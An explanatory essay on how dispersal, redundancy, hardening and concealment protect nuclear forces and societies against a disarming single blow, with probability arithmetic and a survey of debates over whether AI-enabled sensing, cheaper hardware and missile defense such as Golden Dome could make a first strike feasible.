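# Dispersal, redundancy and hardening as defenses of complex societies against a single blow

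## What a single blow must achieve, and how societies guard against it

Dispersal, redundancy and hardening are ways to keep one attack from disabling all of a country's weapons, leaders, factories and people. Military planners developed these ideas most fully for nuclear forces during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to prepare for a surprise missile attack. The same reasoning applies to governments, power grids and populations, though the figures for these are much less certain.

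A single blow is an attack that is over before the victim can adapt, mobilize or repair. Only the timing defines it, so it may involve thousands of explosions or none. A country with months to respond can build new weapons and move its factories, but one hit by a single blow has to make do with its residual capacity, which is whatever the blow left standing.

### Retaliating, governing, rebuilding

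An attacker who wants to settle a conflict in one blow must remove the victim's ability to retaliate, and probably its ability to govern itself and to rebuild as well. A country can lose one of these abilities and keep another. A submarine can fire its missiles after its country has stopped functioning, and a country that has lost every missile may still have a parliament, a harvest and most of its engineers.

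Retaliation requires surviving weapons and somebody able to order their use. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, argued in 1962 that the command system must be able to survive attack, according to *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a compilation of his statements by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Government needs more than a link to the missile crews, and in the mid-1970s a joint committee of the US Congress planned hearings on fallout shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and continuity of government, meaning plans for lawful authority to pass to successors and keep working after leaders or capitals are lost.

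Rebuilding has had the least study. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War assessment, the questions about national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis". Analysts counted direct effects and assumed a war of two exchanges, one Soviet and one American, partly because they had no method for analyzing a longer war.

A blow must do very different amounts of damage to cause defeat, collapse or extinction. A defeated country stops resisting or accepts terms, though most of its people may still be alive. A collapsed country has no working national government or industrial economy, though tens of millions of its people may survive. Extinction leaves no population able to sustain itself. Destroying a few hundred launchers and some command posts might be enough to defeat a country, but an attack meant to cause extinction would have to account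 for every remote village and ship's crew. Arguments about a decisive blow often go wrong by treating evidence that people would survive as evidence that their state would.

American war planners aimed at the middle bar, collapse, which is far short of extinction. A 1964 review of the US nuclear war plan, which the National Security Archive (2018) obtained and published, included an option to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power" and to destroy it as a "viable" society.

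### How much retaliation is enough

In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Its opposite is a first-strike capability, by which he meant the ability to eliminate the victim's second-strike forces (the weapons that would otherwise survive to hit back), not just the ability to shoot first.

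His department tried to quantify "unacceptable". The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* proposed a threshold of 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. The threshold later fell to 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, as recalled by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their 1971 book. Their office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads, the shares rose only to 21 and 72 percent. Soviet people were evidently more dispersed than Soviet factories, and beyond that point each further warhead added little destruction.

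In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry, but his own analysts expected 100 weapons to destroy more industry than that. Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment" that the Secretary reached and the President and Congress accepted. It reflected what officials thought would deter Moscow, and nobody had derived it from a study of when societies stop functioning. Under either version of the standard, roughly three-quarters of the Soviet population would have survived the immediate attack.

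Experts still disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and the answer affects how many warheads an attacker must destroy. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, divides them into optimists, who think a threat to a couple of cities is plenty, and pessimists, who want certain and far heavier retaliation. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, argues that even one working warhead could do unacceptable damage, so an attacker would have to be sure of destroying or disabling every one. By the Pentagon's 1960s standard, an attacker could miss dozens of warheads and still escape assured destruction, though few leaders would regard that as a success.

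### The four defenses

**Dispersal** means spreading assets over many places so that no one strike reaches them all. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026), the United States keeps its Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos across several states. An attacker has to aim at each silo separately. Bombers on a runway, by contrast, are what McNamara called "soft and concentrated targets".

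**Hardening** protects an asset so that only a very close or very strong hit destroys it. Engineers measure it by the blast pressure a structure can withstand. In the mid-1960s the Department of Defense estimated that Soviet silos for one family of missiles could withstand 200 to 400 pounds per square inch. Press assumes 3,000 pounds per square inch for a Russian silo in his calculations.

**Redundancy** means having several assets or routes that can do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one is lost. By McNamara's count, American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons in 1967, and he thought 400 delivered weapons were enough to wreck the Soviet Union. If an enemy had destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons, the rest could still have done that damage.

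**Concealment** keeps an asset's position unknown through hiding, movement or decoys. Iraq used all three to protect its mobile Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircrews reported destroying about eighty launchers, but the official survey that Loss cites could not confirm any, and most of the wreckage seems to have come from decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles. In the 1960s, the Pentagon considered a missile ship built to look like a merchant vessel. McNamara's main reservation, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for 1968 to 1972, was that the ship might prove vulnerable.

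A country can also do without all four by launching before the enemy's weapons land. China has shifted toward this posture, according to congressional testimony by Gebara (2026), even as it expands its silos and mobile missiles. McNamara told Congress in 1962 that warning and quick response protected forces less reliably than hardening, dispersal and mobility, and forced a commander to commit the bombers very early in a war. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff compilation, he said the country could buy and run 250 hardened and dispersed Minuteman missiles or six missile submarines for the five-year price of one wing of B-52s with its tankers and missiles.

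### The nuclear triad

The best-known combination of these defenses is the nuclear triad of land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The American version has 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles and 14 Ohio-class submarines, each able to launch up to 20 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Of about 1,770 deployed US warheads, some 970 are on submarines, 400 on land-based missiles and 300 at bomber bases in the United States, with another 100 in tactical bombs, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), a summary from Argentina's defense university, UNDEF. China also has a triad. The American one developed largely because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, and the strategic rationale came afterwards. That rationale, as the strategist Bernard Brodie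 put it, is that no sensible enemy would attack the land-based missiles without high confidence of destroying most of the other forces at the same time.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a country has *n* assets, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that destroying one asset does not change the chance of destroying another, the chance that the attacker destroys all *n* is *p*ⁿ.

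If the probability *p* of destroying each asset is 0.95, an attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all of 10 assets. Against 100 assets, the chance falls to 0.6 percent, and on average five survive. A value near 0.95 is realistic, since Press estimates that two modern American warheads have about a 96 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo. But to be 99 percent confident of destroying all 100 assets, the attacker needs a *p* of about 0.9999, or one failure in ten thousand attempts, which few weapons of any kind achieve even on a test range.

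An attacker who accepts a few survivors has better but still poor odds. At *p* = 0.95, the chance that at most two of 100 assets survive is about 12 percent.

All of this rests on independence, and real assets share parts, designs, suppliers and communication lines. A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that disables many supposedly independent assets together. Let *c* be the probability that such a cause disables everything. Either it occurs, and nothing survives, or it does not, with probability 1 − *c*, and the attacker is back to destroying assets one at a time. The total chance that none survives is therefore

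*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.05, *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100, the result is about 5.6 percent, compared with 0.6 percent without the common cause. The common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of the danger.

| Number of assets | Chance of destroying each | None survives, if independent | None survives, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
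| 100 | 0.99 | 37% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 99% | 99% |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.00002% | 5.0% |

In the last row, tripling the force from 100 to 300 makes piecemeal destruction practically impossible but hardly reduces the total risk, because that risk cannot fall below *c* however large *n* is.

### Shared flaws and different kinds

In a small example from October 2010, a fault in the underground cable system at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming cut normal communications with 50 Minuteman missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force, for 45 minutes (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centers in the late 1990s (Pessin, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the routine status queries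 five control centers send to the missiles fell out of step and jammed the system. Neither the silos' concrete nor the distance between them protected against this kind of fault. The Air Force insisted that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010).

Flaws in a weapon's design can reach further. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, found that one-third of modern US warhead designs had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve serious problems. The problems affected many thousands of weapons, and engineers had judged every design reliable when it entered service. All three worked at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and were arguing against tighter limits on testing, so their findings call for some caution. Several of their cases involved safety or a weaker explosion than expected,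 and the laboratories had corrected them all. Still, any flaw that does stop a weapon from working would be present in every copy, so building more copies would not protect against it.

Using different kinds of assets protects against common causes of failure that adding more of the same kind cannot. Suppose the 300 assets are divided into three unlike groups of 100, each with its own separate 5 percent risk of a common cause. Total loss now requires all three groups to fail. Each group has a 5.6 percent chance of failing, so the chance of total loss is 5.6 percent cubed, or about 1 in 5,800, compared with 1 in 20 for 300 assets of one kind. The gain disappears if the groups have a hidden dependency in common, such as a command network or a warhead component.

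McNamara's costings for President Johnson show the same effect in dollars. Under a light Soviet attack, each thousand pounds of surviving payload cost $6.9 million over ten years on Minuteman II and $31.8 million on Polaris, the submarine missile. Under a heavy attack, the Minuteman figure rose ninefold, to $62 million, while the Polaris figure did not change. A defender who did not know which attack to expect had good reason to own both.

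The Cato Institute (2013) disagrees that this justifies three legs. Its analysts argue that no adversary can destroy all the American missile submarines, and that there would be time to adjust if that changed. The argument is reasonable as long as the change is visible in advance, but there would be no such warning of a hidden flaw or a detection method that a rival has kept secret.

Analysts disagree about whether an attacker could beat these odds. Some argue that something always survives to retaliate or rebuild, because the attacker must succeed everywhere at once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that better sensors and more accurate weapons are steadily removing the hiding places. Others think an attacker need not strike every target, since losing leaders, communications or a network's most connected points might disable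 the rest.

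## The case that something always survives to retaliate or rebuild

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, many people thought the bomb favored whoever struck first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built it, called it a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A country that destroys its enemy's cities and loses its own days later has gained little from surprise. Even the victor would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that.

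He thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker, even if it was not certain. The attacker's belief that there was a good chance could also be enough: "The prediction is more important than the fact." But he wrote that the bomb would encourage aggression if an aggressor could use it without fear of substantial retaliation, so the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could hit back.

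### Survival has to be built

By the late 1950s, many writers assumed that two nuclear-armed countries would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter (1958) disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked closely with the Air Force. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten obsolete American bombers carrying ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

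The ratio of missiles to shelters explains this figure. With ten thousand missiles, the attacker can fire a thousand at each shelter, and a thousand independent shots would produce those odds even if each had only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target. Dispersal and hardening did not help ten bombers against that many missiles.

Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weapon with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has only a 33 percent chance of clearing them all.

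He doubted that dispersal could be the main defense, because building and running one more base costs far more than delivering one more weapon against it. Still, he thought deterrence was feasible for a country that kept making hard choices about basing, operations and defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine took his paper to mean that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal", which would cost more.

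### How few survivors are enough

Later theorists returned to Brodie's point and argued that the surviving force could be small. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that a few warheads deter an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying them all, since losing even a few cities would outweigh almost anything the attacker could gain from war. Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, argued that once each side can devastate the other, having more warheads gives very little advantage.

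McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any sane leader would recognize in advance that losing one city to one hydrogen bomb would be a catastrophic blunder. In the 1980s he used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that survivable nuclear weapons produce by existing, regardless of either side's war plans or exact number of weapons.

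This is a much lower threshold than McNamara's 400 delivered weapons, but it is a claim about what leaders fear, which calculations of blast damage cannot confirm.

### The attacker's harder task

An attacker has to find and destroy every weapon that could do unacceptable damage within minutes or hours, because any crew that learns of the attack in time may fire. Silos, submarines and mobile launchers each require different sensors and weapons to find and destroy. A plan that works perfectly against silos and launchers still fails if it misses a submarine. The defender needs only one such survivor to succeed, but success under Wohlstetter's hurdles means delivering a weapon, so a missile that survives without orders does not count.

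The attacker also cannot rehearse the full attack. A navy can practice following one submarine, but trying to corner all of the enemy's submarines at once, or testing malicious software on its real command network, might look like the start of a war. Planners therefore have to rely on models, and the defender hides the facts they need to make those models accurate.

Suppose the planners report a 99 percent chance of success, but there is a 10 percent chance that their model has missed something important, in which case the true figure is 50 percent. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94 percent. Better weapons cannot raise it above 95 percent unless the doubt about the model also shrinks.

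Whether 94 percent is good enough depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the attacker gains from success and *L* what it loses from failure, both compared with not attacking, and let *q* be the chance of success. On average the attack pays only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If retaliation would harm the attacker twenty times as much as victory would benefit it, the attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, the attacker needs a chance of about 99 percent. Uncertainty can therefore deter an attack even when the defender would probably lose every weapon.

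*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post about advanced AI, similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

Doubts about whether an attack would succeed deter an attacker only if he has them himself. Wohlstetter thought people often missed this, and wrote, "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." The defender may not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are, but the enemy has test results, and can also watch the defender for years and pick the best moment to attack.

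### Submarines, launchers and AI

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have made the best-known recent version of this case, first in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and then on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They ask whether AI could let one country dominate its nuclear-armed rivals.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either country. They attribute this largely to those countries' nuclear arsenals. Russia is the better evidence, since North Korea had resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

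Some argue that to escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons, disable the rival's command network or shoot down whatever the rival launched. AI might help with each.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. But seawater blocks most radiation, background noise hides quiet boats, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of underwater drones to watch even part of an ocean. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine underwater. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one boat could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. American submarines now carry only about 70 each on average, but that hardly weakens his point.

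AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because analysts already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than they can review. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could shrink the area an attacker must search by orders of magnitude. He and Lalwani rely on cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads, decoys, fewer radio signals and faster vehicles. On open ground, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach while a missile is in flight.

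The pair are less sure about command networks. The deepest bunkers lie some 700 meters down in solid rock, where an attacker's bombs cannot reach them even if it finds them. They worry more about cyberattack. Winter-Levy says exploitable flaws may already exist, and that even delaying the victim's response could give the attacker time to hunt submarines and launchers. But he also points out that separate networks run different software, and that the victim might discover the intrusion and respond.

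Missile defense must track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, officials have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the AI's training data. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in before the war.

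The physical limits are the strongest part of this argument. The countermeasures are plausible, and Iraq's decoys fooled aircrews in 1991, but nobody outside government has shown how well nets and decoys would work against a much more capable AI system. Lalwani responds by imagining an adviser telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that the president would believe it or launch hundreds of warheads because of it.

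### From arsenals to societies

The argument looks even stronger for a whole society, because people and skills are more scattered than any arsenal. RAND researchers relied on this fact in 2025 when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In 1946 Brodie worried that the United States kept its executive branch, its presidential successors and its top commanders in one city. He thought a single bomb there might throw the country's resistance into complete confusion, but that an aggressor could hardly count on killing everyone who might lead in a crisis.

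According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, no cyberattack has so far disabled an adversary's society as a whole, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all its capabilities. Winter-Levy also cites Vietnam and the Taliban, which outlasted the United States despite American technological superiority. Those wars took years, so they are better evidence about controlling a population than about recovering from a single blow.

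Rebuilding also needs more than retaliation does. One submarine crew can retaliate, but a recovering country needs power engineers, chemists, seed, fuel and transport, all at about the same time. Suppose recovery depends on 20 such capacities, each with an independent 99 percent chance of surviving somewhere. The chance that all 20 survive is 82 percent. If each has only a 90 percent chance, that figure drops to 12 percent. Survivors can improve the odds by relearning lost skills or importing what they lack, but only if they have time and undamaged neighbors.

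Brodie noticed the same dependence in navies, writing that a fleet might escape the bombs entirely but soon be unable to function without the industry that supplied it. The case for survival is therefore strongest for people and at least some weapons, and weaker for a modern economy.

### Where the case is weakest

Much of this reasoning treats failures as independent. Defenders can only guess at the odds of a common-cause failure, but an attacker who has found a shared flaw and knows how to exploit it may be almost certain to succeed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's best reply is that the systems are varied, but outsiders cannot check how much the secret ones differ.

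The case also needs a cautious attacker. The formula above treats waiting as free, and in a crisis it may not be. If *W* is the loss a leader expects from holding back, perhaps because the enemy seems about to strike, then attacking is the better choice whenever

*q* > (*L* − *W*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 1, *L* at 100 and *W* at 50, the required chance of success falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent, so a leader acting out of fear might accept odds that an ambitious one would refuse.

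Some strategists also reject the idea that one surviving warhead makes victory meaningless. Winter-Levy describes a "damage limitation" school, long reflected in US policy, that sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On that view, destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves something, and being able to do it gives threats more weight. Waltz and Jervis would answer that the remaining 10 percent is still ruinous. The two sides disagree about what a government would accept, so physics cannot settle the dispute.

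Defenders also have to keep investing, and sometimes they fall behind. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence had important and underrated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Winter-Levy cites their work and accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s, but says the United States never came close to a disarming strike.

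Public confidence can also be badly out of date. In the 1950s many people believed that a third of American bombers were in the air and ready for combat at all times. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that the real share was about 4 percent, including aircraft without bombs.

Adapting creates its own risks. Faster launchers have more accidents, and a government that fears for its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. Wohlstetter had already warned, under his first hurdle, that widely dispersed forces with decentralized control would be harder to run safely in peacetime.

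Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most that very rapid progress in AI might give an attacker an advantage before its rivals could respond. Those rivals would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean or a vast missile shield under construction, but they might not notice new software that got more out of intelligence the attacker already collected.

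## The case that better sensors and accuracy are removing the hiding places

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists at Georgetown and Dartmouth, think hiding and protecting nuclear weapons became harder well before recent advances in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that accurate missiles defeat hardening, remote sensing defeats concealment, and smaller arsenals make both easier to defeat. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons, which target an opponent's weapons rather than its cities, and avoid cutting its arsenal.

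### Accuracy, sensing and smaller arsenals

Better guidance has made hardening much less useful. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today.

Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller explosions. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so halving the typical miss distance allows one-eighth of the yield to destroy the same target. Press estimates that the typical miss distance of American ballistic missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, which cuts the necessary yield to about one sixty-fourth. Smaller explosions would kill fewer civilians, which he thinks might make leaders less reluctant to launch a disarming strike.

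Submarines and mobile launchers depend on staying hidden. Cold War satellites and aircraft mostly took snapshots, but drones, ground sensors and newer satellites can watch important sites for long periods. Software can then search the data for faint patterns. Lieber and Press tested this part of the argument by modeling how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads.

Arms control can reduce the number of targets an attacker must destroy. According to a Belfer Center summary, a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves the attacker free to build more conventional missiles, submarine hunters and cyber weapons. Having fewer targets compounds the effect of better weapons. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets has a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. If a treaty halves the number of targets and the chance per target rises to 99 percent,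 the chance of destroying them all rises to about 60 percent.

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep secure forces, and poorer countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

### What the critics dispute

Most critics accept the claim about accuracy. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both at MIT, wrote in a 2018 letter that experts had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, and that countries use submarines, bombers and mobile launchers partly for that reason. They objected more to the treatment of sensors, which listed improvements in finding weapons but none in hiding them.

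Lieber and Press replied that mobile missiles, aircraft and command posts also rely on hardened shelters. They agreed that countermeasures can work but said this favors countries rich enough to keep developing them.

Submarines are the main point of dispute. In another 2018 letter, Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University argued that no sensor consistent with known physics could prevent devastating retaliation from the missile submarines. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. They added that a new American submarine must evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years as well as today's.

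Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected to this use of the Cold War record. They argued that Lieber and Press had assumed their conclusion by supposing that better listening devices and data processing would keep helping submarine hunters. A proper study would begin by estimating the greatest distance at which anyone can detect an American submarine, they wrote, and Lieber and Press had not done this.

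Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, made the similar but gentler point that secrecy had forced Lieber and Press to rely on old data about Soviet boats, so they could show only how vulnerable submarines had been in the past. The Soviet case is good evidence that submarines are not always safe, but much weaker evidence about American boats. Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting American submarines would require enormous spending with a highly uncertain result.

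Ludvik also notes that the North Korean result does not carry over directly to Russia or China, which are far larger, as Lieber and Press admit in a footnote. He adds that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small, vulnerable arsenals, but none of those crises ended in one. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography. A better chance of success might therefore not be enough to make a leader attack, although there have been few such crises to learn from.

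### Early arguments about AI

RAND held three workshops in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Participants disagreed over whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces, according to Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, thought most learning systems would remain open to deception. In these networks, one neural network learns to produce fakes that fool another, and the group thought a country could use the same methods to hide its launchers.

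Press accepts that early systems were easy to fool, but expects more data and computing power to make hiding harder. According to him, even skeptics concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces would survive.

Geist and Lohn think a tracking system can be destabilizing merely because rivals believe it works. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A frightened rival may also build more unusual weapons. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone with an enormous warhead. Geist and Lohn attribute the project to Russian worries about American counterforce weapons and missile defense.

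### When the attacker can outspend the defender

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the fullest current version of the argument, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive. A country with a large lead in AI could design and build sensors, missiles and interceptors much more cheaply than its rivals.

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage. For silos, the advantage could go to the attacker if each new silo costs more than the missiles needed to destroy it.

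These prices are illustrative and assume a hundredfold fall. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is a demanding assumption. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, sales and legal work. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs. To reach one-tenth, they would also have to cut the rest, mainly production and launch costs, by about 70 to 80 percent.

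Pimpale thinks much of that could disappear too, because engineering and testing account for most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, may cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, he accepts that the work would eventually go only as fast as people can run experiments.

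He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a disarming capability. Its rival could build more weapons or disrupt the leading country's AI development, but he thinks disruption would work only if it came early. A treaty could limit satellites or interceptors, though the leading country would have little reason to sign one.

### Why survivors make missile defense necessary

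Pimpale writes that missile defense "makes the whole scheme viable", since even a well-executed strike would probably miss something. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an attacker destroys each of *n* weapons with probability *p*, and its defenses stop each survivor with probability *d*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nothing gets through is

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ.

For 100 weapons and a *p* of 0.95, the results are as follows.

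| Chance of stopping each survivor | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

If a rival launched all 100 of its missiles, a defense that stops 90 percent of missiles would have almost no chance of stopping them all. After a good first strike, the same defense would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from under 1 percent to 61 percent.

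That chance is still too low if retaliation would do a hundred times as much harm as victory would do good. Such an attacker needs a 99 percent chance of success, so its defenses must stop 99.8 percent of the surviving weapons. The calculation also assumes one warhead per weapon, although many missiles carry several. The attacker now faces common-cause failure too. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival's decoys fool the whole defense, adding interceptors cannot raise the chance of success above about 95 percent.

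Existing defenses are far below this level. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the supply would run out after 11 warheads. He proposes adding thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

### Testing the shield

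Interceptors in space would try to hit a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, before it releases warheads and decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) considered whether the United States could stop a single North Korean missile or ten launched in rapid succession. The society judged that the capabilities of current American defenses are low and will probably remain so for 15 years, a period that includes Pimpale's mid-2030s. It set aside Russia and China because their larger and more sophisticated forces would be even harder to stop.

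Part of the difficulty of intercepting missiles from orbit is geometric, so cheaper engineering does not remove it. An interceptor has to be close to the missile when the missile launches, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of the constellation is always too far away. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

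President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching his order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its 7,800 space-based interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* (2026). Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts the price of those interceptors at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile in the largest salvo they could stop.

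The official estimate for Golden Dome is about $185 billion through 2035, far below CBO's $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but the two figures may be for different systems. CBO said it could not estimate the cost of the Pentagon's plan because officials had published so few details (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told lawmakers that outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). He has also told Congress that space interceptors might be too expensive to include. The first phase is meant to deter only an attack on American leaders or a limited strike by a rogue state (El Cronista, *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, 2026).

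Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected that the Golden Dome missile defense system could cost anywhere from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the space interceptors, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Pimpale's proposal is not absurd by CBO's estimates. At their implied price of about $94 million per interceptor, 100,000 interceptors would cost $9.4 trillion now, or $940 billion if the price fell tenfold. A superpower could afford the lower figure over 20 years. At CBO's rate of 780 interceptors per missile, 100,000 could engage about 128 missiles at once.

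The cost-exchange ratio is harder to reverse. Each extra missile the rival could launch in the same salvo would require another 780 interceptors, which would cost $7.3 billion even after the tenfold fall in cost. A first strike helps the attacker, because if it destroys 95 percent of the rival's missiles on the ground, the rival must build 20 more for one more to survive. Suppose each missile costs $100 million. The rival would pay $2 billion for that survivor, still much less than the attacker would pay to stop it. If the strike destroyed 99 percent, the rival would have to pay $10 billion, which is more than the attacker would spend on interceptors, though the attacker would also have to pay for the extra weapons its first strike would need. On these assumptions, cheaper interceptors reverse the ratio only when the first strike is already close to perfect.

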